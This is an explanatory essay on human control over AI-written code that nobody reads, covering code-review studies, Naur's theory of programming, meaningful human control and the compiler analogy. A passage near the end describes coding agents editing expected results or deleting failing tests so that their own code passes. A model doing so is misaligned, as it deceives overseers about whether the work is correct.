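# Human control over AI-written code that no person reads

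## Source code, code review and human control

Source code is the text of a program, written in a programming language that trained people can read. For most of the history of software, a person wrote that text, and on careful teams a second person read it before the program went into use. Since 2025, AI systems have taken over much of the writing, and they produce code faster than anyone can read it. Some teams have responded by reading less of it, and a few have stopped reading it. Unread code is code that goes into use without any person having read its source. It raises the question of how far people still control a program that they know only through its behavior, the tests it passes, another AI system's report on it, or a mathematical proof.

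### From a request to a running program

The owner of a small online shop might want to refund customers who return an item within a month. That wish is the intention. She also has many assumptions that she has never put into words, for instance that the month should start when the parcel arrives, because customers can't judge an item before they receive it.

A specification states what a program should do, in ordinary language or formal notation. Hers is one sentence: refund the full price if the customer asks within 30 days. A shop assistant could work with that, but it leaves open when the 30 days begin.

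Source code cannot leave that open, because the program needs a date to count from. The rule might come out like this:

```
if days_between(order_date, today) <= 30:
    refund(price_paid)
```

These two lines count from the order, not the delivery. A reader with a little training can see this because the word "order" appears in them.

Before a processor can run this text, a program called a compiler must translate it into machine code, the numeric instructions that the processor executes. On an Intel chip, the comparison with 30 can become three bytes, 83 F8 1E, where 1E is the number 30 in base sixteen. People can read machine code (also called a binary) only with great effort, and they cannot tell from those bytes that the comparison has to do with an order or a delivery.

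Customers deal with the running program, which processes actual dates and payments. A customer whose coat takes 31 days to arrive has already lost the right to a refund. The owner never wanted that, and her specification did not require it.

### How code gets written and accepted

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little supervision. Given the owner's sentence, an agent would search the shop's files for the part that handles payments, edit it, run the program, and use any error messages to try again. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and the coding agent Claude Code, studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). A typical session had about four turns. Each instruction from the person led to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output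 on average, and sometimes to over a hundred actions.

The same study used an AI model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). Counting from the order date would probably be classed as an execution decision, though it mattered to the customer whose coat was late. People also delegated more when they knew more about the task. An instruction from someone the model rated an expert led to twelve actions and 3,200 words from Claude, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. The study left out runs with no person at the keyboard, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity, so the true share of delegated decisions may well be higher.

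On most teams, whoever writes a change to a shared program, human or AI, submits it as a pull request, a proposal to change the code base that someone approves or rejects. In code review, a person or another program examines the change before that decision, usually by reading the diff, which shows the lines added and removed. Tests run alongside the review, and each one feeds the program a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. For the refund rule, one test might use an order from ten days ago, which should bring a refund, and another an order from ninety days ago, which should not. The two lines above pass both tests, but so would a version that counted from the delivery date, if the orders arrived the next day.

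These arrangements assume that the author of a change remains available. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) describes them: a commit, the saved record of one change, carries a name; a reviewer can later ask a colleague what they did and why; and a protected branch, a guarded copy of the code, can block a change until the review or some required check has passed. Once an agent's session ends, there is nobody to ask. Kainan and Hershman, who work for JFrog, a seller of tools for managing software, propose signed logs of agent sessions, but one can accept their account of the problem without accepting that solution.

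### How far reading has receded

In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for programming with AI without reading the code. You "forget that the code even exists", he wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2025). Karpathy accepted every change, no longer read the diffs, and pasted error messages back in without comment. When the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". Fowler, in *Vibe Coding*, also reserves it for disposable software with a limited audience, because the results often have problems with correctness, security and maintenance. Willison enjoyed it for prototypes but held that developers must be accountable for the code they produce.

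Professional use has gone well beyond weekend projects. Dan Shapiro's *The Five Levels* sorts companies on a scale modelled on the American road-safety agency's levels of driving automation. The scale runs from "spicy autocomplete", which finishes what a programmer has begun to type, to the "software factory", which turns specifications into software.

AI generated 25% of Google's new code in 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Claude's share of the code at Anthropic was in the low single digits before the release of Claude Code in early 2025, according to Scientific American. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026) reports that Claude's share of merged code passed 80% in May 2026, and TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic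 com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) gives a figure of more than 90% for September 2026.

Figures for how much code AI writes don't show how much of it people read. A company where AI wrote all the code would report 100% whether people read every line or none. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* describes Google's 75% as code that AI generates and human developers then review. At Anthropic, according to WinBuzzer, engineers choose the work, review the changes and decide what to merge. But some agent-written pull requests are merged without human review, and the software company StrongDM forbids such review outright.

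The percentages are also hard to compare. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's leadership put Claude's share above 90% when the figure for production code was just over 80%, because the higher number included scripts and experiments. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. That is a looser category than Google's, and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) treats the industry-wide share as unmeasured. A high share can also overstate how useful AI is. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that AI lets people easily generate a lot of very low-value code, which raises the percentage but adds little to what gets done.

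Low-value lines still take reviewers time to read, though, and the volume of code has grown enormously. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. By the autumn, TecStudio was reporting a 45-fold rise in productivity. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said in January that he had shipped 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. Someone who spent an entire eight-hour day reading those 27 would have under 18 minutes for each. Human review has become the constraint inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, likewise names reviewing as the next bottleneck. Anthropic's essay, as excerpted by skybrian, describes an automated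 Claude reviewer that reads proposed changes before they can merge.

### Directing, verifying and intervening

Control includes directing, verifying and intervening, and a person can keep one of these abilities while losing another. Directing means telling the agent what to build. The shop owner does this when she types her sentence, and again if she adds that sale items do not count. Verifying means knowing what the agent actually built. Intervening means stopping the program, changing it or reversing what it did, for example by switching off automatic refunds, restoring last week's version or paying the customer with the late coat after all.

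Karpathy's vibe coder still directs the AI and can intervene crudely, by asking for another change or throwing the program away. But the coder can barely verify the program, because the only check left is watching it run. This makes directing and intervening less effective too. An owner who does not know that her rule counts from the order date has no reason to give a better instruction, and nobody switches off a program for a fault nobody has noticed. By the time someone does notice, some of the damage may be permanent, because restoring the old version does not bring back customers who left or money that went to the wrong people.

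When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, with much weaker models than today's, more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work to AI. Staff who spoke to Anthropic (2025) tended to delegate tasks whose results they could check easily, or where quality did not matter much. Trust also grew with use. One engineer compared this to using Google Maps at first only for unknown routes and later for the daily commute.

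### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have worked on a more demanding notion of control that came from the debate over autonomous weapons. Many campaigners and governments wanted people to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but no one had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply one that would also cover civilian systems.

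They deny that having a person "in the loop" is enough. Someone can be present and still lack the information or the options to affect the outcome, like an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. An engineer who approves a pull request without reading it is in much the same position. The approval helps to put the refund rule into effect, but the engineer would have given it even if the rule had been wrong.

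Their first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. They adapt it from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a person knows something only if the belief would have been different had the facts been different. For the shop, let P stand for "this customer ought to get a refund", judged by the reasons that count. The program tracks P if two things hold:

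- if P were true, the program would pay;
- if P were false, the program would not pay.

Both have to hold over a wide range of possible circumstances, including new ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate how this can fail with an image classifier that sorted wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. The shop's program relies on the order date in the same way. It pays nearly all the right people while parcels arrive the next day, but in a postal strike the order date would no longer be a reliable guide to who should be paid.

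The reasons that count can belong to designers, programmers or legislators as well as the owner, so consumer law may matter as much as her wishes, and people can disagree about whose reasons are relevant. On this account, a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. The condition also requires the system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, which bears directly on unread code. A refund program that happens to behave perfectly does not meet this requirement if nobody can show that it would go on doing so.

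Tracing, the other condition, requires that at least one person among those who design or use a system understands what it can do and can answer for what it does. A drunk driver may be incapable of a responsible choice at the moment of the crash, but the crash traces back to an earlier choice to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to systems that involve many people and machines. A pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system should check beforehand, or have others check, that it will let her do what she ought to do. If finding a fault was not her job, responsibility may trace back to the engineers or inspectors. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

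The shop may have no one who can explain the refund rule. The owner cannot read code, the engineer approved the code without reading it, and the agent's session is over. The name on the commit shows whom to contact, but that person may not understand the rule any better than the customer does.

Neither condition mentions reading source code. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow any number of layers of software between a person and the final effect, and pilots understand their aircraft without studying every line of the control programs. People can therefore accept both conditions and still disagree about whether to stop reading code, depending on whether they think other evidence can yet give people enough understanding to meet the conditions.

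### What reading costs

A team that reads all its code can finish work only as fast as its members can read. Suppose an engineer used to spend one hour a day on review. If everyone's output rises eightfold and reading speed stays the same, review takes eight hours, the whole working day. Beyond that point, a faster agent only adds to the queue of unreviewed code. The programming blogger ezyang (2026) observes that reviewers were scarce even before AI, and argues that anyone who treats AI output as code to read has "already lost the game". The blogger advises engineers to read less, steer more and make the model justify whatever does not make sense, but calls vibe coding a trap.

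If people read none of the code, the cap disappears and they depend entirely on other evidence. AI Hero's *Vibe coding* describes this as giving up inspection for speed, which is reasonable for prototypes and one-off scripts but riskier the longer the code stays in use and the more depends on it. If the only evidence is how the program behaves, people will miss some faults. For example, a program that writes a password into its log files looks the same to its user as one that does not.

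## What people gain by reading source code

People who read a program's source code may spot defects, such as a line that logs passwords. Programmers usually give finding defects as the main reason for code review. Review also ensures that more than one person knows how the program works, and a team needs that knowledge to change the program later.

### How a review works

Suppose the shop's refund rule arrives as a pull request. The reviewer sees a short description, a list of the files that the agent changed, and the diff. Before she can judge the change, she has to build a mental model of what the program will now do. She might conclude that when a customer asks for a refund, the program counts the days since the order and pays if there are no more than 30. To check this, she may have to open files that the agent didn't change, for example to find out whether `order_date` holds the day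 the customer paid or the day the parcel left.

She then compares this model with the intention, which she can do only if she knows the intention. If she knows only the owner's sentence about 30 days, the code looks fine. If she also knows that the owner wants customers to have a month with the item, she will stop at the word "order" and leave a comment next to it. The submitter then edits or defends the change, and she approves it or asks for another round.

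For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, a 2013 study at Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 developers as they reviewed code. The developers' main difficulty was understanding the change, and above all they wanted to know why someone had made it. Some began with the description, while others went straight to files they knew. When the text was not enough, they ran the code, emailed, or, 20% to 40% of the time, talked to the author in person. A reviewer can't question an agent whose session has ended, though a new session can read the same code and offer an explanation.

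Familiarity with the code made a large difference. Of the 873 programmers who answered a survey for the study, 91% said they took longer over files they did not know, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which tended to be deeper and to concern subtler faults.

### What reviewers catch

The best-known studies of code review predate coding agents, so they describe people reading other people's code. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments by subject. In their survey, 44% of programmers gave finding defects as their top reason for reviewing, but only 78 of the comments (14%) concerned a defect. Twice as many (29%) suggested improvements, such as making code more readable or removing unused lines. The next largest group was questions and answers about what a change did and why. Most of the defects were small. Of the 78 comments, 65 dealt with logic, such as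 a wrong expression in a condition, and only five with security.

Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, also reported from Microsoft that about 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain. The 15% figure is not enough to support the title because, as Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* points out, the share of comments about defects is not the share of defects that reviewers detect. If a reviewer identifies three bugs and makes 17 remarks about style, 15% of her comments are about defects. She may have found every bug in the change, if there were only three, or missed nine out of ten, if there were 30, and the Microsoft data fit both cases.

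Czerwonka and colleagues found that when reviewers were new to a part of the code, its authors judged only 33% of the reviewers' comments useful. By the third review of the same part, the figure was about 67%, and by the fourth it had reached the project's long-term average. So reading a change also makes the reader better at judging the next one. Someone who stops reading a fast-changing program for half a year presumably loses much of that advantage.

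McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, tested whether software components with weak review had more defects after release. They studied three large open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. For each component, they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after a release. They then used regression to control for other known predictors of defects, such as size, complexity and earlier defects.

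Components generally had more defects when their changes got less review. The model for one Qt release predicted at least one defect in a typical component if fewer than 60% of its changes had gone through review. It predicted five if 84% or more of the changes had been approved only by the people who wrote them. Approval without discussion also went with more defects in all three releases that had enough data. An extended version, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), adds reviewers' expertise to the factors linked with quality, which fits the Microsoft findings.

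These are correlations, though, and some are weak. A component that nobody cares about may get both careless review and careless programming, and better review alone would not then prevent its defects. The share of changes that went through review was a significant predictor of later defects in only two of four releases. In the same Qt release, 1,201 of the 1,339 components had been fully reviewed. Of these, 222 (about 18%) had a later defect, compared with 32 of the other 138 (23%), and the difference was not significant in McIntosh and colleagues' test.

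One study classed a review as hasty if the reviewer approved code at more than 200 lines an hour. By that standard, an engineer who spends an eight-hour day reviewing 27 pull requests, the number the head of Claude Code shipped in one day, can review only about 60 lines of each without being hasty.

### Naur's theory of programming

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is what programmers come to know while they work, and that the program text is secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity in this sense can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

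A programmer with a theory of the shop's software can say which part of the business each piece of code deals with and why the code is the way it is. She can also respond sensibly to a new demand. If the owner decides to accept returns of Christmas presents until the end of January, she knows whether to change the number 30, change the starting date or add a separate rule, and what else the change would break.

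Naur supported his view with examples from practice. In one, a group of programmers wanted to extend a compiler, written by another group, to handle a slightly larger language. They had the full annotated text and extensive design documents, and could ask the original programmers for advice. Even so, in several major cases they proposed patches that ignored facilities the compiler already had and the documents discussed at length. The original group saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Later, other programmers took over the extended compiler without that help. After about ten years its original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

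He concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A computer may still run it and produce useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He thought recovering the theory from documentation alone was "strictly impossible", and advised new teams to discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh.

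People who want engineers to keep reading code often appeal to Naur, but he held that reading the text is not enough and that a newcomer has to work alongside people who already have the theory. Others put more trust in the text. Burke (2026), in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, contrasts Naur with Donald Knuth, whose "literate programming" combines code with explanatory prose to pass the theory on to readers. The essay *Holding A Theory* describes an early, mistaken reading of Naur in which the program's structure bears out its programmers' theory.

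Naur's evidence, a few cases he had seen or heard about, does not show that recovery is impossible. He himself says that a revived theory would be costly and might differ from the original. That weaker claim is easier to believe, and it still matters for control. A new engineer who reads the refund rule can see that it counts from the order date, but not whether somebody chose that date for a reason.

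### Who holds the theory of an agent's code

When an agent wrote the code, perhaps no one ever had the theory of the program. Burke notes that a language model does not learn during a session. Any continuity comes from feeding earlier text back into it, so on Naur's view the programmer has to build and retain the whole theory. An agent arguably meets most of Ryle's definition, since it can explain its code, answer questions about it and change it on request. But the next session has to start again from the text and whatever notes the last one left, and Naur thought that the theory could not be rebuilt that way.

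When a coding agent's change needs repair, the same agent often repairs it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed pull requests that open-source projects had accepted from five coding agents, mostly in the first half of 2025, and looked for later changes that repaired them. The same agent product submitted 69.6% of the repairs, though not necessarily in the same session. A program can therefore go on receiving changes when no person holds its theory, and by Naur's test it is not quite dead. The people in charge are still poorly placed to judge whether a change fits the program. Agents' changes also needed repair more often than people's did, at 3.68% against 2.34% over the same period. Within the same projects, the odds of needing repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes.

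*Skills for the future software profession* (2026) anticipates that agents will carry the knowledge of software engineering and people will carry the knowledge of the organisation. For the refund rule, the owner would know what customers need and the agent would know where the program stores its dates. But to notice the fault, someone has to know both that customers need time with the item and that the code counts the refund period from the order date.

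Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, argues that reviewers cannot rely on reading agents' changes to keep their theory of a program up to date, because "reviewing a change is not deriving it". He imagines an engineer who designed the part of a payment service that retries failed payments. Each payment carries a unique key, and her code rejects any key it has seen before, so that nobody is charged twice. Over six months, an agent reworks this part of the service. She approves every change, and all the tests pass, but then customers report double charges. Relying on her theory, which was right about the old program, she looks first at the code that rejects repeated keys and finds it working correctly. One of the agent's changes had moved the step that creates the key, so each retry now gets a new key and looks like a new payment.

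Ginac offers this as an illustration and has not tested how often it happens. He suggests testing it by giving engineers faults in code they worked out themselves and in code that changed without them, taking away their AI tools, and seeing whether a reminder to check carefully closes the gap between the two. If it does, the engineers were only inattentive.

How people review code probably matters too. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of practitioners' accounts of losing their understanding of software, concludes that reviews reveal this loss only if reviewers probe the reasoning and assumptions behind a change, as well as what the code does. In *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, ezyang describes doing this on PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Language models tend to write overly defensive code, with checks for errors that the rest of the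 system already rules out. ezyang could get these checks removed by pasting review comments into Claude Code, but sends the comments to the colleague who let the checks through, because that colleague may not know the rule that makes them unnecessary. ezyang sees review mainly as a way to keep a team in agreement about what the system should do.

### Experiments on understanding

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested what people know about their own code after an agent helps write it. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board and two symbols per turn. Each student got one of two tools at random, both based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files and let the student accept or reject the edits. The other was a chatbot that could not see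 the files and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so its users had to write the code themselves or adapt the snippets. The instructions did not mention that a test would follow.

The test had twelve questions about the student's own program, of which the student could now see only short extracts. Some questions were about which functions the program contained, and others were about what an extract was for or how the page would behave if the extract changed. The students then had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the chatbot for this part, including those who had started with the agent.

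The agent's users finished the original task faster and more accurately, but they did much worse on the questions. The gap was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call a large effect. On the extension, they did only slightly better than the chatbot's users, although they started from better code. They did worse once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of that code. It seems that the agent's users understood their program less well, which roughly cancelled out the advantage of starting from better code.

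This mostly compares writing code with prompting for it. For unread code, the more relevant comparison is among the agent's users, who differed in how carefully they reviewed its edits. Students who accepted edits file by file got 78% of the comprehension questions right, compared with 62% for those who typed their next prompt, which accepted the edits automatically. But these groups had only seven and six students, and the careful students had also scored higher on an earlier quiz about web programming, so they might have understood more anyway. Even the careful students scored below the average for the chatbot's users.

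The study is also limited because the participants were students, the task was small, and today's agents are much stronger than one based on GPT-4.1. A professional would also rarely have to extend a program without an agent. Still, the result is relevant to human control, because people who cannot work on a program by themselves depend on the agent to tell them what the program does.

A study with a wider range of participants found a smaller gap. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short piece of Java code themselves and produce another with an AI chat. The experimenters then planted errors in both, such as a plus turned into a minus, and asked participants to find them. On average, participants finished 20% faster and found 11% more of the errors when they worked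 on the code they had written themselves. Those who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task had significantly lower comprehension.

Earlier experiments that Oertel and colleagues review had mixed results. Shen and Tamkin found that developers who learned an unfamiliar library with AI help scored lower on a later quiz. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension, though they had only 21 participants. In a study of 15 people, Qiao and colleagues found that an AI assistant improved people's performance but not their understanding of the code, though those who kept verifying its output understood more. People seem able to use AI and still understand the result if they put in effort that the tool does not require.

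### Why AI-written code is harder to review

Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that programmers need to understand a system better when they work with AI than when they work without it. Someone who tries to change unfamiliar code by hand usually can't make the change work until they understand the code, so their own failure stops them. An agent's change may arrive having already passed every automated check. The reviewer can then approve it in the sincere but mistaken belief that she understands it, and nothing will correct her. (Her name will also be on a change that she can't explain.)

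A programmer has to judge her own understanding, and psychologists have found that people do this badly. In research that Spinellis cites, people overestimated how well they understood devices such as sewing machines and can openers, and they were more overconfident about explanations than about facts. He expects the same with algorithms and designs, and he expects junior programmers to be most at risk because recognizing that they lack a skill requires that same skill.

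Faults in AI-written code may also be harder to see. People make mistakes when they are tired, overloaded or stuck on a wrong idea, and a colleague who thinks differently may notice them. A language model generates likely continuations of a text, so according to Spinellis its faulty code still looks plausible. Counting from the order date is one example, since many real shops do it. People also tend to trust automated systems too much. This automation bias leads them to accept a system's wrong suggestions and to overlook what it has left out.

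Spinellis is arguing from general psychology and does not compare how many faults reviewers find in AI code and in human code. Agents also run their code and fix many errors before anyone sees it, but this does not necessarily make reviewing easier, because the faults that survive are likely to be hard to spot. Spinellis's advice to be "even more vigilant" is less convincing. Ginac cites research on automation in which neither training nor instructions to verify eliminated such lapses, even among experienced operators.

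### How many agent pull requests people review

GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, records the comments and approvals on each pull request. Researchers have used these records to count how often people review agents' work, and their results seem to contradict each other.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, a Carnegie Mellon University study, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the agent pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, close to the steady rate for human pull requests. But for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. The corresponding figure for human pull requests was 21.5%.

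Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent pull requests in popular projects and found no recorded review of any kind for 61.4% of them. AI agents were the only reviewers of another 22.6%, so 84.0% had no recorded human review. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues mistakenly cite the 61.4% figure as the share without human review.

That is far from 14%, probably in part because the data cover different periods. Duma and colleagues used the AIDev dataset, and the portion of it that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues analysed ends in July 2025. Agarwal and colleagues also found that most agent pull requests merged that month had no human review. The falling rate they report covers only merged pull requests, while the AIDev count also includes unmerged ones, which may never need a review.

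The choice of projects matters even more. For some of the projects the dataset also contained human pull requests, which allows a fairer comparison. The third row of this table follows by subtracting the second from the first:

| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | Some human participation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By agents, all projects | 33,596 | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| By agents, projects with human pull requests in the data | 9,616 | 28.9% | 30.1% |
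| By agents, remaining projects | 23,980 | 74.4% | 10.2% |
| By people, same projects as the second row | 5,574 | 34.5% | 30.8% |

Within the same projects, people took part in reviewing agents' and humans' pull requests at almost the same rate. The alarming overall figure comes mainly from the other projects, where people may well review very little code, no matter who writes it.

The studies also differ in what they count as a review. Duma and colleagues count only comments, so they miss a maintainer who reads every line and approves without commenting, but include one who types "lgtm" (looks good to me) without reading the code. Human comments on agents' work often don't evaluate it. In projects with both human and agent authors, 26% of the human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix something, compared with under 2% on human pull requests.

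Agarwal and colleagues show that agents' pull requests get more independent review than people's if the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if that developer counts as the author. Both choices are defensible. The developer did not write the code and can read it with fresh eyes, but also chose the task, wants it finished, and may still hold any misunderstanding that went into the prompt. A developer who had always assumed that the refund rule's 30 days start with the order would see nothing wrong with the code.

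Yu and colleagues, whose work Agarwal and colleagues summarise, followed individual reviewers and found that their oversight weakened over time, with more approvals and fewer comments. Oversight can weaken in this way even while the share of pull requests without human review falls. A project might start to require human approval for every agent pull request while its engineers get used to the agent and read each change less closely. The number of approvals would then rise even though the engineers were reading less.

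People would be less well informed about agents' code than about human code even if both were reviewed at the same rate. The author of an unreviewed human pull request can usually explain it, but there may be nobody who can explain an unreviewed one from an agent. With 14% of each unreviewed, that could be true of about one in seven of the agents' changes.

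## Is AI-written source code like a compiler's output?

Programmers rarely read the machine code that their compilers produce, and some people expect them to treat agents' source code the same way. In *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits reports hearing this comparison repeatedly at a meeting of AI engineers in New York, and rejects it. Whether the comparison holds depends on why people trust compilers.

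### The argument from compilers

In the early 1950s programmers wrote machine code and copied memory addresses by hand. In 1952 Grace Hopper built a compiler, A-0, that did a month of this work in five minutes. *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error* (2026) quotes her as later recalling, "I had a running compiler and nobody would touch it." Decades later, some programmers resisted the language C because it gave them less control than assembly language, a readable notation for machine code.

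The sceptics were right that programmers would lose control over individual instructions. In return, programmers could write much larger programs and think more about what those programs should do. Reading all the machine code would take far longer than reading the source and would rarely reveal a fault.

Someone who wants to stop reading agents' code can argue in the same way. Compilers had faults when people began to rely on them, so agents don't have to be perfect. They only have to make so few mistakes that reading their code is no longer worth the time. Human reviewers miss faults too, and agents improve every year while reading speed stays the same. An engineer who insists on reading source code but never looks at the machine code may just be reading at the level that was customary when she learned to program.

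Programmers stopped reading machine code routinely, but they still can and do read it when they have a reason. Compiler Explorer, a website that shows a program's source next to the resulting assembly code, handles 92 million compilations a year. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, the aviation standard DO-178C requires extra checks on machine code that engineers cannot trace back to the source.

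### How compilers earned trust

A compiler translates a defined language. The C standard, for example, sets out what each construct in C means. For most programs and inputs, this determines what the machine code should do, so anyone can show when a compiler gets it wrong. The compiler may choose which instructions to use and in what order, as long as the program still does what the source requires.

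As programs grew, nobody could check every machine instruction, so people came to rely on other kinds of evidence that the instructions were correct. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) traces this history. In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards published test programs for FORTRAN, one of the first widely used programming languages. Such a set of tests, called a conformance suite, can test any vendor's compiler because the correct results follow from the language's definition.

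In 1998 Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed translation validation, which checks each translation separately. After the compiler runs, another program compares the source with the output and tries to prove that they behave alike. If the proof succeeds, the compiler's inner workings no longer matter for that translation.

Xavier Leroy's CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, comes with a proof that covers every translation at once. A computer has checked the proof, which dates from the 2000s. Its main theorem is roughly this:

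- if CompCert translates source program S into output M without reporting an error, and S has a defined behaviour, then M behaves in a way that S allows.

"Behaviour" here means what the program exchanges with the outside world and whether it ever stops. The theorem does not cover how long the program takes to run, or source programs to which the C standard gives no meaning.

Most programmers use compilers that have no such proof, like GCC, which dates from 1987, and these have earned trust through use. Millions of programs pass through the same compiler, so when one user finds a fault, the repair helps everyone. An agent's program for the owner's shop, however, may run in only one place. Experience with the agent's other programs shows how often it makes mistakes on average, but not where the mistakes in this program are. That average may also go out of date within months if a new version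 of the model replaces the agent.

### One instruction, two programs

Suppose the shop owner writes: "Take 10% off orders over $100, and accept $10 vouchers." She gives this sentence to two agents. One of them applies the discount before the voucher:

```
if total > 100:
    total = total * 0.90
total = total - voucher
```

The other deducts the voucher before it looks at the total:

```
total = total - voucher
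if total > 100:
    total = total * 0.90
```

A customer with $105 of goods and a voucher pays $84.50 under one version and $95 under the other. The most obvious tests don't reveal the difference, because both versions charge $180 for a $200 order without a voucher and $40 for a $50 order with one.

The owner did not specify which step comes first, so neither agent mistranslated the sentence. By contrast, if two compilers translated the same version of the code and the resulting programs charged different amounts, at least one compiler would have a bug.

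Programming languages leave some choices open too. In C, a compiler may call the two functions in `f() + g()` in either order. A careful programmer can learn from the C standard that the order is open and avoid depending on it, but nobody has a list of the choices that the owner's sentence leaves open.

Better agents will guess right more often. They can also ask the owner, which a compiler cannot do. But an agent asks only if it notices a choice, and if it asked about every choice, answering would take the owner about as much work as writing the program herself.

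Trail of Bits argues that even exact input does not solve the problem. One of its engineers asked three leading models of the time to translate a C function that adds 1 to a whole number into Python. All three wrote `return n + 1`. On most computers a C integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and the C standard does not define what happens when a program adds 1 to that number, while Python returns the next number.

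This example is weaker than it looks, because the Python version gives the same result as the C code wherever C defines one, and C compilers guarantee no more than that. CompCert's theorem makes the same exception. The models could not determine whether the original programmer relied on what one particular compiler did at the limit, because that information was missing from the C code, just as the order of the discount and the voucher was missing from the owner's sentence.

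### Different code from the same prompt

According to Trail of Bits, a basic difference is that compilers are deterministic, meaning they produce the same machine code every time from the same source, version and settings. An agent will probably write different code if it gets the same prompt twice. Asked to "add error handling", it might check the inputs, return error codes or log the errors. Setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero makes its answers more repeatable, but only until the provider updates the model.

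Repeatability alone would not make an agent trustworthy. An agent that always deducted the voucher first would be repeatable, but it would be wrong every time if the owner wanted the opposite order. A compiler that chose at random between two equivalent sets of instructions would still preserve the program's meaning. People can ignore machine code because compilers preserve meaning, and determinism mainly makes it easier to check that they do.

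Randomness causes the most trouble for teams that keep the prompt and throw away the code. Suppose the owner changes "$10 vouchers" to "$15 vouchers" in her prompt and has an agent write the program again. The new program may also apply the discount in a different order. What people learned about the old program from tests, complaints or months of use may not be true of the new one.

The team can avoid this by keeping the code and having the agent edit only the lines that need to change. But then the code is the only full record of what the program does, so a programmer cannot delete it and rebuild it from the prompt the way she can rebuild machine code from its source.

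### Agents that can change their tests

Unlike a compiler, a coding agent often has influence over the tests used to check it, because the tests are files in the same project. To make a failing test pass, an agent can repair the program, change the expected result or delete the test. Ferris and Bonilla count this influence among the differences between agents and compilers. An agent that deducts the voucher first might also write a test that expects $95 for the $105 order. The test would pass, but it would show only that the agent's code and test were consistent with each other.

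Trail of Bits gives an example of what tests can do when an agent doesn't change them. A developer ran Vendetect, the company's tool for finding copied code, and it crashed. Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself repeatedly, which can exhaust memory in Python, and submitted a long rewrite. The engineer who had written the function months earlier found the explanation plausible, and Vendetect no longer crashed with the new code.

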